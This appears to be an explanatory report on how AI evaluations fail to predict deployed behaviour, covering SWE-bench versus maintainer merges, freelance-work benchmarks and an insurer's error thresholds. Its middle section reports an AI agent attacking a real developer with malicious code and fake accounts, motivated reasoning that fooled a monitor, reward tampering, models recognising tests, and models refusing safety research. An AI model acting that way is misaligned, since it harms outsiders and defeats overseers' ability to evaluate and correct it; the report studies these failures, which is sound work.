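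The inquiry might lead to changes, but the release of its findings has been slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg learned in October that the report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections.

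The military also has fewer people to find out whether its targeting is improving. Politico reported that Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Livingstone dates these cuts to February, the month of the strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Lewis considers the failure to assess the effects of strikes a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because without those assessments a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

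## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Programmers can check much of their work automatically, so software is one of the easiest fields for scoring AI systems. In open-source projects, anyone can read the code and propose changes, usually on GitHub. Maintainers then decide whether to merge each change into the main version. For an AI agent that writes such changes, passing a set of tests is the subtask, and whether to merge the change is the deployed decision.

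### Bug reports and hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the standard benchmark for this kind of work. Each problem comes from a real, resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It writes a change to the code without seeing the tests.
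3. The benchmark runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass if the change resolves the issue.
4. It also runs tests that pass on the old code and should still pass, in case the change has broken something else.

The model solves the problem only if every test passes. Some of the original problems were unclear or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024, it published a selection of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

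Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganizes a team around the model. The director infers that a model that passes tests will also produce code that the team can use.

Maintainers care about more than whether the code works, because other people will have to read it and build on it. One task in METR's *Research Update* (2025) asks for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. One of the project's 26 test cases for it checks that extracting the middle emoji from a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand returns the pizza. None of the tests checks whether the function is documented or whether another programmer could follow the code.

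### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand, looking for five kinds of problem, and found that none was ready to merge.

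| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests were more likely to have a working main function, as expected, but passing had little apparent relation to the other problems. Passing changes also needed less repair work. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing change mergeable and an average of 42 minutes across all 15 changes, which implies about 48 minutes for a failing one. But 26 minutes is about a third of the time that maintainers took to do the whole task themselves.

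METR's staff, not the maintainers, made these rough estimates from four passing changes. Both projects also have stricter standards than much commercial software. METR's David Rein warned readers against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

### What maintainers would merge

For its next study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

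On average, the share of problems for which a maintainer would have merged the model's change was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share for which the change passed the tests. To account for maintainers turning down human code too, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written for the same problems and that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

METR treated that 68% as the best score possible under these conditions and divided the models' merge rates by it. Suppose a model passes the tests on 56 of 100 problems and maintainers would merge 21 of those changes, which is close to the study's averages. Dividing 21 by 0.68 gives about 31, so the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 35 points to 25. METR's adjusted figure was 24.2 points. Even after this correction, maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the changes that passed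 the tests.

The 68% used in the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would still leave a gap of 18 to 30 points in the example.

Reviewers also differ in how picky they are about details. To reduce this effect, METR asked the maintainers to rate how close each change was to being mergeable, and counted every change they rated above 80%. About 85% of the human changes met this easier standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

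The studies deal less well with the objection that agents can revise their work. A human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, while the agents had one attempt. The human changes in the comparison were final versions that a maintainer had already accepted. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. Its results cover only an agent's first draft, so they don't show how many rounds of comments, or how much of a maintainer's time, a mergeable version would take.

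Some of the study's other choices favored the models. METR deleted debugging files that agents had left behind, and it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a flaw in all four passing changes in 2025. It also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests. When it checked 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, it found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem.

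### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not properly resolve the issue even though they passed the tests.

These reasons point to different weaknesses in the benchmark. If a change passes but does not resolve the issue, the tests have missed the kind of error they are supposed to catch, and better tests could catch it. Rejections for code quality are a clearer case of what Messick called construct underrepresentation, because the tests were never designed to measure readability.

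The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not do what the issue asked. Claude 4 Opus then turned many test failures into changes that worked but were badly written. Its test score improved while its merge rate hardly moved, so a buyer who looked only at test scores would have overestimated its progress over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

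Estimates of how long a task AI can handle depend heavily on the standard for success. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers would accept the code. Both figures are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

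The gap may also help explain why experienced open-source developers in METR's early 2025 study worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, even though the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. A developer who has to repair a change that passes the tests may save little time, though METR says only that the gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

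OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, for reasons that had little to do with whether maintainers would merge the code. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The tests or the problem description had serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the rest of the benchmark.

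Some tests required details that were missing from the issue. In one problem from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the issue, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. Other tests checked for extra features. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

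The other fault was leakage. Because the projects are public, some of the problems and solutions were in the models' training data. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code of a fix when given the task's ID and asked for its text and solution. Leakage can also help a model pass an unfair test. In a problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 drew on Django's release notes from its training data, which place such a parameter around that version, and it solved the problem. A model that had not been trained on the notes could have written equally good code and failed.

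Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the two effects can partly cancel out. Neither affects the argument from METR's studies, because even if a benchmark used fair tests and secret problems to measure more accurately whether code works, a maintainer could still reject half of the code that passed.

OpenAI's audit is consistent with METR's finding that the tests wrongly rejected a change for only one problem in 27. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. It also asked whether the tests could reject working code, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the rejected code, which might also be badly written.

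OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra dates this to July 2026. Besides unfair tests, the auditors found tests that checked too little to catch incomplete fixes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, this was the fault human reviewers chose most often.

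Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail showing how its makers checked the problems, which unstated requirements the tests enforce and what the makers did about leaks. With that audit trail, the imaginary engineering director would have known about the faults OpenAI found, but would still have needed somebody to review the model's code to learn how much of it the team could merge.

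### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard like the maintainer's to freelance work. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had done them for pay. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

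An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare its work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. The evaluators judged 45.6% of all AI deliverables poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete. One failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed every time if they had all rejected everything.

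Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reported results for three models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported newer results in November.

| System | Reported by | Projects completed to the client's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025 | 2.5% |
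| GPT-5.5 | Center for AI Safety, 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Center for AI Safety, 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Center for AI Safety, 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, November 2026 | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Judging a whole project can expose faults that a test of one part would miss. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A benchmark that scored only the picture could have given it a high mark. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch the fault. This is one reason the Center for AI Safety still relies on human evaluators, after an automated judge gave two new models more than twice their true scores.

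### Is the gap closing?

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is strong evidence that AI agents can now finish far more work to a standard a client would accept. The index scores the whole deliverable, so better performance on a single step would not have been enough to produce this rise.

The rise in scores from 2025 to 2026 reflects both better models and better working conditions. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The center says this improved results, which supports the objection that one-attempt tests understate what agents can do.

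The index cannot show whether the gap between code that passes tests and code that maintainers merge has shrunk. It leaves out back-end programming, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, so it covers little of what maintainers review. Tracking the gap requires measuring both outcomes on the same tasks, as METR's study did. In that study, the merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR counted only the models that were the best of their time, the merge rate rose 4.1 points a year more slowly, with a very wide margin of error. The gap may therefore have been growing, stable or shrinking in 2024 and 2025. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with models from late 2026.

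Recent tests at the research group Epoch AI suggest that the strongest models can still get much of a task right without producing acceptable work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks based on the group's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round with those two models and four others, and reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Eleven tasks at one employer are a small sample, but the tests included the model that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

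A success rate of 41.3% is too low for a client to use an agent's work unchecked, since most projects would fail. But a client could still save time by letting an agent try every project, checking the result and hiring a freelancer only when it fails. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable. If clients checked as quickly, this policy would save an average of about four and a half hours of human work on a project that takes a freelancer 11.5 hours. At a success rate of 2.5%, it would have saved about six minutes. Real clients would probably take longer to check, because they have no professional's version to compare with.

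Whether an attempt is worthwhile also depends on its cost. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If an attempt cost the full $150 and succeeded 41.3% of the time, it would save an average of $83 in fees on a $200 project, the median price in the index, so the client would lose money. On a $633 project, the average price, it would save an average of $261 and be worth the cost.

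## AI agents that call an act harmful and still do it

An AI agent that writes code can usually also run programs, send messages and use websites, so it can do harm while working on a task. To test for this, evaluators can describe an act and ask the model whether it is wrong, or they can give the model tools and a goal, put a harmful shortcut within reach, and record what it does. The first method measures only a subtask, because a deployed agent also has to decide whether to carry out the act. A model can judge an act harmful and still do it, much as ChatGPT Health named the danger in the asthma case and still advised waiting. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers it a much harder scientific problem to find out whether models will misbehave than to find out what they can do.

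### An attack during a security test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI models could break into computer networks it had built for the purpose. It gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

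Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic also found that a mistake in the instructions had put the intended solution off limits, which made the task very difficult or even impossible to solve within the rules. The model turned to the outside project only after its permitted attempts had failed.

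During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

### Replays with the facts corrected

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full report, tested this by replaying the incident. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to process, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers used such a summary to change what the model knew:

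1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 corrections. Some stated that the developers were outside the authorized targets, that nothing in the test network used their software, and that the attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
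4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

They ran 25 replays at each of nine correction levels, from none to all 16. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But its attack rate did not fall, and it continued the attack in every replay with all 16 corrections. Continuing the attack includes preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action.

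A direct order stopped Mythos 5 much more often than the facts did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. That rate is still worrying for an agent given an explicit prohibition, but it shows that the model could usually stop.

The set-up may have encouraged the attack. Even the corrected summary contained a ranked list of next steps, most of which were part of the attack, and a model that treats such a list as its plan has some reason to continue. But the same list was there when Mythos 5 answered the researchers' questions, and the model still said that the attack would do harm.

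Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person may have led the other models to assume the maintainer was real.

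### The gap in simpler experiments

Models also act against their stated values or their own reasoning in settings where nobody gets hurt. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked language models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty or independence, in situations covering 12 countries and 11 social topics. They then had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it, from a set of about 14,800. The choices often failed to match the stated values, and the mismatch varied considerably between models and situations. Both parts were questionnaires, however, so the study shows that models can give conflicting answers to two kinds of question, which is weaker evidence about agents with real tools.

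*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, comes closer to action. They had language models play a game like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player must balance using the best machine so far against trying the others. A well-known rule gives each machine a score, in a standard version

score = average payout + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of plays so far and n is how often the player has tried that machine. Suppose that machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 20 plays and machine B has paid 0.5 over two. After these 22 plays, A scores about 1.16 and B about 2.26, so the player should try B, about which little is known.

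The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 to calculate the machines' scores and act on them. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it chose the machine with the highest score only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the machine that had paid best so far. A test that graded only the calculation would have given the model a high mark despite its poor choices.

### Why judgment and action come apart

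Perhaps a question and a task are just different prompts, and a model has learned different responses to each. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over less to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This fits all three experiments, but it mostly describes the gap and doesn't explain why a model's errors would favor continuing the attack.

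Another possibility is that the model never considers the harm during the task. In the replays where a model attacked, between 11% and 57% of its written reasoning records mentioned possible harm to real people, depending on the model. Many attacks therefore went ahead without any visible thought about harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports that recognizing the harm early made attacks less common, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If so, a reminder at the start of a task might help. Failing to consider the harm cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some models mentioned the harm and attacked anyway, and in the slot-machine game the correct reasoning came immediately before the wrong choice.

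The third explanation is that training rewards finishing the task, so it favors reasoning that lets the model finish. Järviniemi and colleagues call the result "motivated reasoning". They asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 types of invalid argument in its answers. In 90% of the answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it assumed that the attack was authorized, then argued that the maintainer had to be part of the test because a proper test would never authorize an attack on an outsider.

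Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers also repeated their questions after each turn of the 25 replays with all 16 corrections. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed during those replays and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

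Some evidence about training also supports this. According to TechSpot, Anthropic found in April that more than 10% of its training environments had possible faults, such as broken tasks or ways to earn a reward by cheating. In a separate experiment, a model it deliberately trained on 80 vulnerable environments learned to attack simulated infrastructure, tamper with its rewards and evade monitoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree, so the experiment shows that such training can cause the problem, but not that it caused the July attack.

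For Mythos 5, the evidence favors the training explanation, because it is the only one of the three that predicts errors in one direction. That evidence is still indirect, since AISI lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also narrow the gap between reasoning and choice, as it did when Schmied and colleagues trained models on their decision tasks. A good result in those tasks required acting on the reasoning, whereas an agent in a hacking exercise can be rewarded for capturing the target even if it ignored its own objections.

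### Scoring what agents do

If a model's reasoning is biased towards its goal, reading that reasoning is an unreliable way to catch misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in an earlier incident with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look justified. Scoring the model's actions avoids this problem.

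AISI did this in 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a security challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking somebody outside the challenge, from looking into them to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
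|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

In the replays, the models in this table that were also in the main comparison had consistently answered that an attack would cause harm. A benchmark with only that question would have given them similar scores, but their behavior here ranged from never attempting an attack to attempting one in most runs.

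The last column matters because models with the same score can pose very different risks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked impractical. The rate could be much higher for a more capable model with the same inclinations, or with an easier target. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for its long reasoning.

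Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in these scenarios but often did in the replays. The replay results include preparation, while the table covers only attempted delivery. The replays also began with an attack under way, whereas in the scenarios the model would have had to start one. A developer who tested only whether agents start attacks could miss a model that readily continues one, for example after taking over a task from another agent.

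Counting only harmful acts can also make an unhelpful agent look good, because an agent that refuses every task would have a perfect record. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research.

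Measuring a low rate accurately takes many runs. The 0.3% rate for Mythos 5.1 comes from a single attempt in 300 runs. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At a 1% rate, an agent that meets 10,000 such situations would attempt about 100 attacks.

### Models that recognize the test

A model may behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. AISI found that Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, although when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose as a test of its conduct 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, were much more aware of being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test.

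A simple calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. If a model recognizes the test in a share a of runs and never attacks in those, its measured attack rate is

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when it does not recognize the test.

If Opus 5 attacked as often as Mythos 5, 60% of the time, whenever it did not recognize the test, it would have to recognize the test in about 98% of runs for the measured rate to be 1%. That condition is hard to meet, so something besides recognition probably improved too. But less recognition could still hide a serious problem. If a model recognized the test in 90% of runs, a measured rate of 1% would mean that it attacked in 10% of the rest.

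In its own audits, Anthropic checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that this recognition shaped a concrete choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. Readers cannot correct the safety results for this effect without knowing its direction and size. Running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test would give a rough estimate.

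A test can also overstate how readily a model would attack in real use, if the model attacks because it believes that nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. Models can also mistake real settings for simulated ones. In July, Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was a real person, and OpenAI has found signs that models believed they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. An agent that behaves well only when it believes the world is real could do real harm when it makes this mistake.

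Real incidents avoid the problem of models recognizing a test, but they are hard to compare and come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, after the maintainer rejected its code. AISI's July test used the real internet, which made it unusually realistic but also put real people at risk. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, so its future tests will be safer but may be easier for models to recognize.

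## Designing an evaluation around the deployed decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps for drawing a conclusion from a benchmark score: state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They apply these steps to scientific conclusions, such as whether image recognition is making progress. For a deployed decision, evaluators also have to start from the consequences of the possible errors, because these determine how much evidence is enough. And they have to decide in advance which result would stop the deployment, because a company that has already bought the software will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

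### The cost of each error

The hypothetical insurer can let its computer pay or refuse each claim based on the extracted fields, or it can pass the claim to a clerk who reads the whole file. Suppose a wrongful payment costs $400 and a wrongful refusal costs $8,000, counting the harm to the customer. A clerk's check costs $20 and always finds any mistake.

Checking a payment is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 20/400, or 5%, and checking a refusal only if the chance is above 20/8,000, or 0.25%. The insurer can therefore let the computer pay claims without a check even if one payment in 20 is wrong, but refuse them without a check only if fewer than one refusal in 400 is wrong. These are decision thresholds, like those in the net benefit calculation for sepsis alerts. If the clerk caught only half of the mistakes, both thresholds would double.

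People will disagree about whether a family's unrepaired roof should be counted as an $8,000 loss. The insurer can try other figures to see how much the disagreement matters. At $2,000, the threshold for refusals rises to 1%, which is still a demanding standard.

### The weakest link

The use argument for automatic refusals has at least six links:

1. The software reads 99% of fields correctly on the vendor's forms.
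2. It does about as well on the insurer's own forms, including poor scans.
3. The fields that decide a claim are all correct often enough.
4. Those fields contain everything that bears on the decision.
5. The insurer's rules give the right answer when the information is correct and complete.
6. Customers, clerks and repair shops don't change their behavior in ways that spoil the results.

The vendor's test supports only the first link. Checking the insurer's own forms for a few days would provide evidence on the next two. The fourth link is the weakest, because field accuracy has no bearing on it and the insurer already knows of a counterexample, the letter showing that a customer was in hospital. Its failure can also cause a wrongful refusal, which is the more expensive error.

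The insurer can test this most cheaply by running the software on past claims and picking out those it would have refused. Experienced clerks then read the complete files, including every attachment, and decide each claim without knowing what the software would have decided. This also tests the second and third links, because it will reveal a misread date that leads to a wrongful refusal. Measuring field accuracy more precisely would cost less, but it would leave the attached letters unread.

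### A result that stops deployment

The thresholds determine how many files the clerks must read. If a share p of the computer's refusals is wrong, the chance of finding no wrongful refusal among n randomly chosen files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the insurer wants at most a 5% chance of approving automatic refusals when more than 0.25% of them are wrong. It then needs

(1 − 0.0025)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 1,197.

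At $20 per file, that costs about $24,000. For payments, where the threshold is 5%, the same calculation gives 59 files, or about $1,200, and the difference comes entirely from the costs of the errors.

Before anyone opens a file, the insurer can now write down its rule that the computer may not refuse claims if even one refusal among the 1,197 is wrongful. If 3% of the software's refusals were wrong, the clerks would have a 95% chance of finding one within the first 100 files. But good software could also fail. A system that wrongly refused only one claim in 1,000 would be well within the threshold and would still fail about 70% of the time. The insurer could instead check a larger sample and allow a few errors, but that would cost more.

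The insurer may do better to let the computer pay claims and have a clerk check every refusal. The checks protect customers from the start and gradually supply evidence the insurer would otherwise have to pay for. Clerks who see the computer's verdict may simply agree with it, much as some physicians gave up correct answers after seeing an AI assistant's wrong ones, so some clerks should read the files without seeing the verdict. This is an example of the last step that Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend. Because the evidence did not support letting the computer refuse claims on its own, the insurer narrows its use to paying claims or referring them to a clerk.

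### Frameworks for builders and buyers

Sometimes a team should ask whether to build a model at all. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) translates validity theory into questions for making that decision, about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data are suitable for it.

Suppose the insurer wanted to replace its written rules with a model trained on past refusals. Its records show what clerks decided, not whether they were right. The insurer discovered mistakes only when customers appealed, so its data treats a wrongful refusal as correct if the customer gave up. A model could match these records perfectly and repeat the mistakes, just as the health-cost software accurately predicted the wrong outcome. The insurer could find this problem by asking about the data before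 training starts, but not by testing the model on more of the same records.

Salaudeen and colleagues start with a finished evaluation and a proposed claim based on it. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't. They then ask whether the claim concerns the same property that the test measured, and whether the argument relies on a construct. "The software reads dates on our forms" is a claim about a criterion. "It will handle claims well because it understands documents" relies on a construct, so it needs evidence that the software understands documents and that this understanding will make it handle claims well.

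The answers determine which of five kinds of validity need the most attention. The right-hand column applies each to the insurer.

| Kind of validity | Question about the claims software |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the test forms cover all the documents that customers send? |
| Criterion | Do higher field scores go with fewer wrongful refusals? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect reading, or memory of forms seen in training? |
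| External | Will the score hold at other branches and on next year's forms? |
| Consequential | What happens to customers if the insurer acts on the score? |

Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against discarding a benchmark that fails to support an ambitious claim, since it may still support a narrower one. Their approach suits a buyer who has a vendor's scores and little else. Coston and colleagues' questions are more useful to a builder, who can still change the target or abandon the project. In both cases, someone has to estimate how serious errors would be to decide how much evidence to collect.

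### Choosing among six kinds of test

Reading old files is one of several ways to test a decision. This table compares the main kinds of test, again for the insurer.

| Test | What the insurer does | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Compares extracted fields with a clerk's reading | Accuracy for each field and type of form | Whether the fields are enough to decide a claim | A few days of clerks' time |
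| Stage-by-stage count of losses | Follows claims through every step and records where each wrong decision began | Which step causes most errors | Whether repairing that step would help enough | Experts who read whole files |
| Interactive simulation | Lets the software request documents from simulated customers | Whether it asks for the right documents | Whether real customers would send them | Building and checking the simulator |
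| Silent trial | Runs the software on incoming claims and hides its output | How it would decide current claims | How clerks and customers would react | Weeks of waiting and a review of disagreements |
| Randomized trial | Handles a random half of claims the new way | The difference the new process makes | Rare harms and slow changes in behavior | Many claims, and risk to some customers |
| Monitoring after release | Tracks appeals and audits random claims | Failures that are rare or appear late | What would have happened without the software | Harm that occurs before anyone notices |

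A silent trial is often the best choice for a system that will work on live data, because it tests the system without exposing anyone to its mistakes. Two of the three studies of the revised Epic sepsis model were silent trials, in which staff did not see the alerts. The insurer should do more than count how often the software agrees with its clerks. When they disagree, someone has to find out who was right, and even when they agree, both may have missed the same letter.

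A randomized trial is necessary when the main uncertainty is what people will do with the output. The insurer would need about 4,700 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 1% to 0.5% of all claims. A company that processes thousands of claims a week could collect that many within about a month.

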